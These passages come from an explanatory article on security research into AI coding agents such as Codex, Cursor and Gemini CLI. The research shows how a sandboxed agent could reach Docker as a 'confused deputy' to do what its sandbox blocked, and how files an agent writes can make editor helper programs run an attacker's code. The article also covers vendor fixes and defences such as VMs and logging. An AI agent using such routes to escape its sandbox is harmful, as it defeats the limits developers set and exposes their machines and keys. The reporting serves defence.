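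Another route, through Docker, affected Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Docker is a background program that many developers run to create isolated environments, and it has broad access to the machine. A sandboxed agent that could contact Docker could use it to do things the sandbox blocked the agent from doing directly. The confused deputy here is Docker, an ordinary program that would carry out the request however well the model resisted injection in other cases.

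Pillar sells software that monitors such handoffs, so it has an interest in presenting them as a serious problem. But Pillar lists five of the seven findings as fixed, which supports its account. Google accepted the other two, both in Antigravity, as valid but lowered their rating because it considered them hard to exploit.

These findings make the boundary between the agent's files and other programs the hardest part of the laptop's threat model. Cohen and colleagues recommend running helper programs under the same limits as the agent, blocking access to powerful background programs, and recording which files the agent wrote. That record would let an editor treat a new setting from the agent differently from one the developer typed.

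The developer could also run the editor's helper programs and the agent together in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files. The Python extension would then run the attacker's program inside the virtual machine, where it would find none of the laptop's keys. But when the developer later copies the finished website to the laptop, the attack can start again there if the copy includes the altered virtual environment and the developer trusts the folder in an editor.
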